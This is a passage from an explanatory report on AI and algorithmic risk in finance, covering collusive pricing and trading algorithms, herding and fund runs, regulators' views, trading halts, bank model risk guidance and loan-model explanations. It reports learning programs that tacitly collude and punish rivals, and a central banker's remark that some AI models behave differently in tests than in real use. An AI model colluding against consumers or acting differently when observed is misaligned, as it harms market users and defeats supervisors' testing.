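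When there is little noise, the programs learn to punish a rival that trades too much. They cannot see each other's orders, but an unexpectedly large price movement suggests that one of them has done so. The others then trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit and deters further attempts.

When there is a lot of noise, a large price movement is weak evidence of what rivals did, so punishment does not work. Profits stay high because of a learning error instead. Aggressive trading has more variable results, and a program that happens to lose money on it early in training gives it a low value and stops trying it. It then never collects the results that would show the loss was bad luck. If all the programs undervalue aggressive trading in this way, they all trade cautiously, as members of a cartel would. The lender that wrongly declined self-employed applicants had the same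 problem.

A regulator that looks for punishment after price cuts could detect the first kind of collusion but not the second. Better-designed programs that explore more would avoid the learning error, but they might then be better at punishing price cuts.

### How realistic the collusion experiments are

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle on stable strategies. A shop that changes its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but a program that has learned to cooperate with one simulated opponent may not cooperate with a real competitor's software. Language models reduce this problem because they need no training for the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. It reached prices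 above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, and small changes in the wording of its instructions affected how high the prices went.

The learning rule also affects prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when the programs also worked out, after each period, what every other price would have earned. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared table-based Q-learning with newer methods that use neural networks. The newer methods generally settled on lower prices, and mixing methods in one market made collusion less likely.

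Changing the learning rule does not fully solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) study a seller that uses a standard learning rule with no means of punishing anyone. They prove that if a second seller then chooses its best response to that rule, prices can end up close to the monopoly level, even though both sellers pursue only their own revenue.

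Simulated markets also have few participants and no newcomers, and Calvano and colleagues' results show that extra sellers reduce the effect. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how prices moved. The trading results come only from simulations. A popular share has thousands of traders, any of whom can profit by correcting a mispricing, so collusion is more plausible in thinly traded assets where a few firms dominate.

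### Whether language models follow the herd

In economics, herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other people. Suppose a share is worth either £100 or nothing, with equal probability, and each trader has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Two traders buy, which suggests that both had good tips. A third trader has a bad tip and, taking all three tips into account, values the share at £70. If the price has already risen to £84, the correct value given two good tips, the third trader should sell. If the price has risen only to £60, it is rational to ignore the bad tip and buy.

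Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, compared language models with human participants in classic laboratory experiments on herding. The models herded less and relied more on their own information. They could still be led to herd when herding was profitable and their instructions told them to maximise profit. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it used models from 2024 and early 2025.

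The result is encouraging about panics and bubbles in which people copy each other, but it is less relevant to the danger of shared models. The traders in the experiment received separate tips. Two funds that ask the same model to interpret the same news may get the same answer, and so trade in the same direction without either copying the other.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied runs on an investment fund by having AI investors decide whether to withdraw. When many investors withdraw at once, the fund has to sell assets at poor prices and those who stay bear much of the cost, so it can be rational to leave just because others are leaving. The Q-learning investors all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound. Language models never withdrew in that case, but when the investments were of middling quality, their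 decisions varied and were hard to predict.

Anand and colleagues attribute the runs on the fund by Q-learning investors to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. An investor that stays in the fund while others leave during early, random trials loses money and stops choosing to stay. It never learns that staying would pay if the others stayed too. The same kind of learning error led Dou and colleagues' speculators to trade too cautiously, so its effect on a market depends on which action looks bad early on.

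AI could also make markets more stable. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding. The Bank of England adds that prices could reflect new data faster and more accurately. Evidence from older trading software suggests that AI could also improve liquidity. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied a change in how the New York Stock Exchange published its quotes, which made automated trading easier. They found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies. The period they studied included no major market crisis, so the result does not show whether the software would keep offering to trade during one.

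### How authorities assess the risk

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that advanced AI strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis. It also noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* highlights another possibility the FPC raised, that programs might learn that volatility is profitable and act to increase it.

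The committee has since repeated that the danger lies mostly in the future. In October 2025, committee member Jonathan Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. MPs on the Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. CNA reports that the Bank rejected the charge in a letter published in April 2026, citing its simulations of whether AI agents would herd and make a sell-off worse. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news article on the letter, says that the work also covers remedies, such as adding public-policy aims to the agents' objective functions. A firm would have little reason to adopt such an objective voluntarily, because it would bear the cost while the whole market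 benefited.

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) will have language models manage portfolios in an artificial market and will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. According to its summary sheet, the project's aims include finding out what makes the agents' decisions correlated and whether they amplify stress. These documents describe plans, so they are not evidence that AI agents would cause a crash.

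The Bank and the FCA also chair the AI Consortium, a forum with industry members. Its minutes (Artificial Intelligence Consortium, 2026) describe a workshop on how AI could spread problems between firms. A failure at a shared supplier could cause disruption within minutes, while correlated errors could build up slowly and become visible only when someone compares several firms. Participants suggested that supervisors should ask whether each firm can use AI agents safely, and also whether the wider system can observe, test and contain them. Members warned against forecasting specific outcomes and preferred war games that explore how things could go wrong.

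As of November 2026, the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee is also concerned about agents that move customers' deposits. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised the same point that month, saying that agents acting quickly for bank customers could accelerate a bank run even if every instruction were legitimate. The article also reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk, but their worries included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in AI share prices, so the figure does not measure concern about herding.

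In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named market correlations as one of the main AI-related vulnerabilities. It has since produced 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. Business Quarter says they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These are mainly tasks for individual firms, and a fund that did all of them well could still be one of the 60 in the forced-selling example.

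### Trading halts

A trading halt gives people time to find buyers and check whether a price makes sense. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in the main S&P 500 futures contract stopped the fall in that contract, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. A pause this short can be enough when the problem is a temporary lack of buyers.

Halts can also speed up selling, because investors who expect a closure have a reason to sell before it comes. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. The market closed early on the rule's first day and again three days later, the second time within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule.

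A trading halt based on a share index would not have helped in August 2007. The S&P 500's worst fall that week was about 3%, and the first US threshold for a halt today is a 7% fall. The quantitative funds were losing heavily because some shares rose while others fell. A halt also leaves funds' debts in place, so lenders can still demand cash from a fund that cannot sell.

Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Switching off agents that are selling would relieve the pressure on prices, but if the same agents also provide most of the offers to buy, switching them off could make prices fall further.

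### Position data and stress tests

With data on positions, a supervisor could check the assumption that each fund in the forced-selling example could not check for itself. If it saw 60 funds with the same holdings and leverage, it could warn them before the first loss. But data on positions show only what firms hold today. Two funds with different holdings can still make the same trades tomorrow if their models react to news in the same way.

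System-wide stress tests examine those reactions. In its first such exercise, which reported in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe market shock. It combined the answers and, in a second round, asked firms to respond to each other's actions. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that their banks did not expect to provide, a mismatch that no firm could have discovered alone. Its second exercise covers private credit and related markets.

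Those answers come from people, who may not know what a learned model would do in conditions it has never seen. Kitco (2024) reports a more direct method from Hall, who said traders should test AI models extensively against each other before using them. Firms will be reluctant to give competitors a working copy of a profitable strategy, so a supervisor would probably have to run the test. Even then the results might mislead, since Breeden notes that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

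### Model diversity and leverage

If firms used different models, fewer of them would make the same mistake at once. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which firms build their agents, and that authorities need to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. For their strongest results, which concern irreversible actions, they assume that no review can stop such an action in time. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper gives a reason for firms to use different models but does not show how much diversity is enough.

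Firms that use different software may still make similar trades. The funds of 2007 built their own models, but they studied much the same historical data and found similar patterns. Even funds with very different models will sell together if they hold the same shares under the same risk limits. A rule requiring firms to use different models could also push some of them towards worse ones.

Lower leverage reduces losses from forced selling regardless of which models the funds use. In the earlier example, a fund with leverage of five has to sell £4 of shares for every £1 it loses, but with leverage of three it has to sell only £2. If each of the 60 funds still had £10 million of capital but held only £30 million of shares, the initial 2% fall would grow to about 3% instead of 14%, and each fund would lose £0.9 million instead of £5.5 million. The funds would earn somewhat less in good years,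 and a fund that cut its leverage alone would give up that profit while still being exposed to its rivals' sales.

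## Model risk management in banks

Model risk management is how a bank checks its own models. It covers models that are wrong and sound models that staff use for the wrong purpose. For example, a lender might use a model of first-year defaults to decide on five-year loans.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

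### The control cycle

The cycle starts with an inventory of every model the bank is developing or using. Each entry records what the model is for, who owns it, and which data and other models it relies on. The bank will probably not run any of the later checks on a model that is missing from the inventory.

The bank then rates each model's materiality. Under SR 26-2, this depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business its output affects. If the invented lender makes 6,000 loans a year, each percentage point of underestimated default risk costs it £58 per loan, or £348,000 a year. The same model would be immaterial if the lender used it only to choose who receives a newsletter. Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data.

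Developers supply the evidence for the model. They state its purpose, explain why they chose its target and data, and report how it performed on records they held back from training, including records from a later period.

Validators then review the model in two main ways, normally before anyone uses it. They assess conceptual soundness by examining whether the design makes sense, including the data, the assumptions and the developers' judgements. No theory predicts what several hundred boosted trees should look like, so SR 26-2 allows validators to compare such a model with other models or to study which inputs drive its output. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what happened, for example 120 predicted defaults with 156 actual ones.

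While the model is in use, the bank repeats these comparisons and tracks the measures of drift described earlier. If performance deteriorates, the bank can rebuild the model or apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to its output. For example, a lender that expects a recession might add two percentage points to every predicted default rate. An applicant's predicted rate of 12% would then rise to 14%, above the 13.8% threshold. The overlay is quick to apply, but it rests on the assumption that the recession will raise every applicant's risk by the same amount, and someone has to remember to remove it.

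Before a bank retires a model, staff need to find any other models that use its output, which is one reason to record these links in the inventory.

### Effective challenge and shared assumptions

These steps achieve little if the reviewers cannot get a model changed. The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to have it fixed. If a junior validator correctly objects to the 12-month target and the head of lending overrules the objection without giving a reason, the validator has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

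A bank can validate each of its models separately and still miss a risk they share. Suppose it has one model for default rates and another for the loss on each default, and developers fitted both to data from the same prosperous years. The bank tolerates errors of up to 25% in each model.

| | Default rate | Loss on default | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 10% | £5,000 | £220 |
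| Default rate a fifth higher | 12% | £5,000 | £104 |
| Loss a fifth higher | 10% | £6,000 | £120 |
| Both a fifth higher | 12% | £6,000 | −£16 |

Both models are within tolerance in every row. A recession is likely to produce the result in the last row, because it raises defaults and lowers recoveries together. SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk and lists its sources as links between models and reliance on the same assumptions, data or methods. To find it, somebody has to search the model inventory for assumptions shared by several models, which the validator of a single model has no reason to do.

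### JPMorgan's London Whale losses

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Other traders called one of them the London Whale because his positions were so large. Reports published in 2013 by a JPMorgan task force and a US Senate subcommittee describe how a new risk model helped the positions grow.

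The model calculated value at risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. At a 95% confidence level, a daily VaR of $100 million means the bank expects to lose more than that on about one day in 20. In January 2012 the office's positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four consecutive days. Staff there believed the existing model overstated the risk and were already working on a replacement.

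The bank approved the new model at the end of January, and the office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the positions had not changed. During the first quarter, the traders roughly tripled the portfolio's net size, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The calculation ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data between them. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended result is 0.2 / 2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. The new method also differed from the old one by design, so the error may not account for the whole fall in VaR.

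JPMorgan had an independent model review group. According to the task force, the group concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the investment office, and required only limited backtesting. It noticed the manual process and asked the office to automate it, but approved the model anyway. The developer had never built a VaR model. Managers in the office were pressing for approval, and the task force found some evidence that this pressure led the reviewers to hurry and made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

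The bank went back to the old model in May. It then revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The formula was a coding error that reviewers would have found by comparing it with the specification. They should also have questioned the assumption that a sudden halving of measured risk reflected a better model, because the people who wanted the new model needed a lower number. But a correct VaR might not have prevented the losses. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly responded by disputing the measures or raising the limits.

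SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan approved the model. It called for independent validation and effective challenge, and the bank had a review group that was meant to provide both.

### US guidance before and after April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories; simple arithmetic and rule-based software are excluded |
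| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks | No size threshold | Mainly those with over $30 billion of assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
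| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) compared SR 26-2 with the older guidance and confirms that the older text stated no asset threshold. The $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 is not strict, since the guidance can also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities.

The narrower definition of a model could let a bank leave hidden assumptions out of its model inventory. JPMorgan's VaR model would still qualify despite its spreadsheets, because it applied statistical theory, and the invented lender's boosted trees qualify too. But the lender sets its decision threshold by dividing 800 by 5,800, and a rule declines everyone above it. Taken separately, the first step looks like simple arithmetic and the second like rule-based software. The lender could therefore validate the trees thoroughly and leave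 the £800 and the £5,000 out of its inventory. A careful validator would review both figures as part of how the lender uses the model, but SR 26-2 does not make that explicit.

The change in the definition of model risk also affects which harms a bank looks for. A model that overcharges loyal customers may raise profits for years. Under the 2011 wording, damage to the bank's reputation was enough to make this a model risk, but now somebody has to connect the overcharging to a financial cost, such as redress or fines.

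SR 26-2 states that supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to follow it. This is a smaller legal change than it appears, because the agencies adopted the same principle for all their guidance in 2021, in rules that SR 26-2 cites in a footnote. The same footnote says that supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

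Four months later the agencies made that backstop harder to use. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 2 November, that defines an unsafe or unsound practice. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC (2026) says that material financial risks take priority over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

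An examiner who saw JPMorgan's spreadsheets in January 2012 would have found a weakness in process and documentation. The examiner would have had difficulty showing that it was likely to do material harm to the bank, which went on to earn $21 billion that year even after the losses.

Generative and agentic AI are excluded, but other machine learning remains in scope, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks that output a number. Some systems combine excluded and covered models. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to boosted trees, only the trees are covered, though their validators should still check the quality of that input. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examining AI is mainly for the excluded systems, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes.

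OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the request as still planned, and it does not appear to have come out by the end of November. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' IT, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but that request concerns technology and security risks rather than model validation. The OCC bulletin also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

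### The UK's five principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own guidance in May 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. It took effect a year later and has five principles:

- identify models and classify them by risk
- govern them, with responsibility at board level
- develop, implement and use them soundly
- validate them independently
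- mitigate the remaining risk, for example with overlays or limits on use.

The steps are much the same as in the United States, but the scope is different. SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, whatever their size.

The PRA's definition of a model is broader and includes methods with qualitative output, so a language model that sorts applications into "refer" and "approve" could qualify. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex decision rules that affect important decisions, even if those rules are not models. The lender's threshold is probably too simple to count as complex, but a bank following SS1/23 would still have to consider whether it does. Like the American text, SS1/23 is guidance rather than law, but the PRA describes it as what it expects of firms and does not promise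 to withhold criticism from those that ignore it.

### The loan model under review

The loan calculation was right only under seven conditions. A competent team following the cycle would find some failures much more easily than others.

| Condition | Where the team might find a failure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is accurate | Outcomes analysis | Found, for approved borrowers |
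| The past resembles the future | Tests on later records, then monitoring | Found, up to a year late |
| The applicants seen resemble those unseen | Review of the training data | Found but hard to measure |
| Applicants do not react to the rule | Monitoring | Symptoms found, cause unclear |
| Other lenders do not change the market | Monitoring | Symptoms found, cause unclear |
| The target captures the goal | Review of the purpose | Often missed |
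| Everything left out is worth nothing | No standard step | Usually missed |

The order reflects what validators are able to compare. Accuracy is easy to check for borrowers because the records contain both the prediction and the outcome, but for declined applicants there is only a prediction. The last two conditions concern what the lender chose to predict and count, which validators cannot test by comparing predictions with outcomes.

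### When the stated objective is wrong

Critics object that validators test a model against its stated objective and seldom question the objective itself. Much of SR 26-2 fits that description, since its testing establishes whether a model "performs as intended" and its outcomes analysis measures performance against the model's objectives and business use.

Three other passages in the guidance give validators more scope. Model development should begin with a clear statement of purpose, so that the model matches its intended use. The review of conceptual soundness covers key modelling choices, which include the choice of target. The agencies also warn that an accurate model that meets its design objective can still carry high model risk if people misuse it.

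The usefulness of these passages depends on how the lender states the model's purpose. If the purpose is "to approve loans that are profitable over five years", a validator can object that a 12-month target does not measure this. If it is "to predict default within 12 months", the target is correct by definition, but the validator could still object that using a 12-month prediction to approve five-year loans is misuse. This may be the most useful application of the passage on misuse.

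Comparing a model's target with its stated purpose does not reveal a problem in the purpose itself. That comparison would have exposed the fault in the hospital algorithm, which predicted spending but was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The insurer that penalised loyal customers wanted profit from renewals, and its optimiser delivered that. A validator applying SR 26-2 to a similar pricing model at a bank would find a suitable target, accurate predictions and no misuse.

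The guidance lets validators challenge a poor proxy for a bank's goal but gives them little basis for challenging the goal itself. Banks rarely publish validation reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often validators challenge even the proxies. There is a reasonable case for leaving the goal to others, since validators specialise in statistics, and directors and lawmakers should decide how much profit a bank gives up for fairer prices. But directors can make that decision only if someone tells them they have a choice.

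### Registers, sensitivity tests and challenger models

A bank can add controls aimed at the objective. The simplest is a register of assumptions, a written list in which each assumption has an owner, a test and a result that would trigger action. The invented lender's register might include these entries, for loans with an average first-year default rate of 6%:

| Assumption | Test | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
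| Borrowers who pay for one year will mostly pay for five | Follow older loans to the end | More than 8% of them default later |
| A default costs £5,000 | Compare with recoveries each quarter | Average cost above £6,000 |
| Declined applicants are as risky as predicted | Approve 80 of them at random | 11 or fewer default, instead of 20 |

Each trigger relates to a decision. If about 8% of loans later default, the average loan stops making money. At a cost of £6,000, the approval threshold falls to 11.8%. If only 11 of the 80 default, lending to that group would roughly break even, and the lender may be turning away good customers.

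A register can list only assumptions that somebody has noticed. Developers have trouble noticing their own, so the lender should also ask collections staff, complaints handlers and the people who set loan terms. One way to prompt them is psychologist Gary Klein's premortem, in which the group imagines that the model has already failed and each person writes down why.

Sensitivity tests show how much an assumption matters. Validators often vary a model's inputs, and they can vary its objective in the same way. In the loan example, counting later business raised the approval threshold from 13.8% to 18.0%, and counting harm to defaulters lowered it to 10.3%. If 500 of the lender's 10,000 applicants fall between 13.8% and 18.0%, and 600 between 10.3% and 13.8%, the lender's choice of what to count determines the outcome for 1,100 people, or 11% of applicants.

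When managers cannot agree on the size of a cost the model omits, the lender can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. For example, if a loan to an applicant with a 12% default risk is worth £104 on average, it stops being worthwhile once the harm from a default exceeds £104 / 0.12, or about £870. Managers may well agree that losing a good credit record costs a borrower more than that, even if they could never agree on an exact figure.

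A challenger model is a second model that the bank runs alongside the one in use, a form of benchmarking that SR 26-2 mentions. A logistic regression trained on the same 12-month target can reveal overfitting or a coding error in the boosted trees. To reveal a bad target, the challenger needs a different one, such as default within five years. Suppose this challenger would reject 400 of the loans that the trees approve each year, and those borrowers have a 17% chance of defaulting over five years. The bank then loses an average of £186 on each of these loans, or £74,400 in total.

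In late 2026, the newest loans the five-year challenger model could learn from would date from 2021, when default rates were unusually low. It is therefore better used to raise questions about the main model than to replace it.

The lender can also track outcomes that are not in the model's objective, such as complaints, missed payments after the first year, approval rates by group, and how many borrowers take out new debt to repay the old. The FCA's comparison of insurance prices for new and renewing customers was a measure of this kind, which the FCA could make without access to the insurers' models. The lender should keep these measures out of model training and staff bonuses, or people and programs will start to optimise them too.

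### For and against the lighter US approach

Supporters of risk-based validation argue that a bank has limited time for validation and should spend it on the riskiest models. Suppose a bank has 600 models and 20 validators, and each review takes one person two months. The team can complete 120 reviews a year, enough to review every model once every five years or the 60 most important ones twice a year.

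Detailed guidance can also encourage box-ticking. The agencies make this argument about their 2023 guidance on suppliers, which they now propose to replace. They say its detailed examples became "de facto checklists" and implied that banks should eliminate risk instead of managing it, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). JPMorgan's 2012 review gives the concern about box-ticking some support, since the bank completed the required step and still approved the model. In *Bank Supervision*, the American Action Forum, a US think tank, expects the new rule on unsafe practices to reduce examiner overreach and compliance costs, but adds that success will depend on implementation.

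Banks had asked for a smaller change than they got. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the government that clarifying the 2011 guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI, but it called that guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk, even for banks adopting AI.

An American Banker opinion piece objects that the change leaves banks to work out the hardest cases alone, namely AI and agentic AI in particular. A second American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks remain responsible for the risks of the excluded systems. SR 26-2 supports this view, since it tells banks to choose suitable controls for tools it does not cover. CNA's sources said in June that AI came up in every bank examination, and that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management.

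Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the agencies to withdraw the policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related threats. She is mainly concerned about cyberattacks, but her objection applies at least as well to hidden assumptions, which often cause damage slowly. If 1,000 of the invented lender's loans each year have a 6% risk of default in the first year and 15% over five, the lender loses £70,000 a year on them. No examiner could call that a material threat to a large bank, but about 150 of those borrowers would default each year, 90 of them after the period the model was built to predict.

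The lighter approach also relies heavily on materiality ratings that the bank assigns before the detailed review. If managers wrongly rate a model as immaterial, it may receive only basic monitoring, and nobody will look closely enough to discover the mistake. Independent checks on a random sample of low-rated models would reduce this risk with modest effort. Reviewing 5% of the 540 such models a year would take 27 of the bank's 120 reviews.

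## Explanations and human review

Validators, rejected applicants and loan officers all have reasons to check a model's decision, but they can't check the same things. A validator can run the model thousands of times, while an applicant gets one letter and a loan officer may have two minutes to review a score. An explanation or review step is useful if it helps one of them find a mistake and get it corrected.

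### Explanations for validators and for customers

A validator needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants. For example, predicted risk might fall for anyone who has had a payment holiday, which would suggest that the model had learned a misleading pattern from pandemic records. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, whether the data were correct and what would change the decision. A ranking of the model's 200 inputs by overall importance helps the validator, but not an applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment. A member of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium made the same distinction between explaining a system's overall behaviour and explaining its individual decisions.

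Both kinds of explanation describe the model, so neither reveals a badly chosen target, such as default within 12 months for a five-year loan.

### Shapley values with two inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP, a widely used explanation method, on his proposal. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and a baseline prediction among the model's inputs.

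Suppose a model uses only two facts:

| Card balances | Missed payment | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 6% |
| High | No | 10% |
| Low | Yes | 12% |
| High | Yes | 20% |

An applicant with high balances and a missed payment has a predicted risk of 20%, and the invented lender declines anyone above 13.8%. If the baseline is a person with neither problem, there are 14 percentage points to explain. Starting from the baseline, changing the balances first adds 4 points, but changing them after the missed payment adds 8. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

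balances = ½ × (10 − 6) + ½ × (20 − 12) = 6 points

missed payment = ½ × (12 − 6) + ½ × (20 − 10) = 8 points

The two values always add up to the full difference. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software uses shortcuts for tree models and random samples of the orders for many other models.

The applicant cannot work out from these values what to do. Subtracting the 6 points for balances from 20% leaves 14%, which suggests that the lender would still refuse a loan after the applicant paid off the cards. But the table gives 12%, which the lender would approve. The estimates differ because the 6 points are an average that includes a case without the missed payment, and this applicant has missed one. Neither figure shows that paying off the cards would make the applicant more likely to repay.

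### The baseline and correlated inputs

A lender that serves people with poor credit might use its typical customer as the baseline, someone with low balances and a missed payment. The baseline prediction is then 12%. All 8 points of difference are attributed to the applicant's balances, because the applicant and the typical customer have both missed a payment. The main reason for the refusal has changed, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

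When inputs are correlated, the analyst must also choose what to assume about an input that the calculation has not added yet. Suppose a different model ignores balances and predicts 15% for people who have missed a payment and 5% for everyone else. Half the applicants have both a missed payment and high balances, and half have neither, so the average prediction is 10%. The prediction for an applicant with both is 5 points above that average.

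If the method fills in the unknown input at random from all applicants, the missed payment gets all 5 points. If it fills in whatever usually accompanies the known input, high balances imply a missed payment, and each input gets 2.5 points. The applicant would then hear that balances counted against them in a model that does not use balances. Random filling avoids this error but creates records of people who do not exist, such as someone with high balances and no missed payment. A model that did use both inputs would have had no such records to learn from, so its predictions for them could be almost anything.

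### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) rejects after-the-fact explanations for important decisions. A simple explanation that does not always match the lender's model is wrong for some applicants, and if it did always match, the lender could use it as the model. Rudin recommends a model that people can read, such as a scorecard, a short decision tree or an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the results.

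*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model that predicted pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated the patients with asthma more intensively. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have denied those with asthma the treatment that kept them alive. Doctors who can read the model can find the asthma term and delete it.

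Readable models may be less accurate, although the credit studies described earlier disagree about the size of the difference. A lender can measure it on its own data before deciding whether to use a complex model. It can also restrict a tree-based model so that, for instance, an extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk. Simpler kinds of model can be hard to read too, such as a scorecard with 200 correlated inputs.

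### How well explanation tools work

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and Spiess, 2022), FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on consumer lending models. In one test, they changed the inputs that a tool had named as reasons for a refusal and checked whether the prediction moved more than when they changed randomly chosen inputs. Some tools passed reliably, even on complex models. No tool was best at everything, and different tools could name different inputs for the same applicant, partly because many credit inputs are correlated. Lenders therefore can't assume that every tool on the market is adequate, but the results also contradict the claim that nobody can explain a complex credit model.

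*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, considers what supervisors should do about models that are hard to explain. It notes that existing guidance on model risk seldom mentions explainability but often assumes it, and that explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable. It proposes that supervisors accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict their use or set a minimum for the capital figure they produce. Accepting less explainable models is sensible if the safeguards work, but a reviewer who cannot tell why a model produced an answer will have more trouble spotting a wrong one.

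### Customers' rights to reasons

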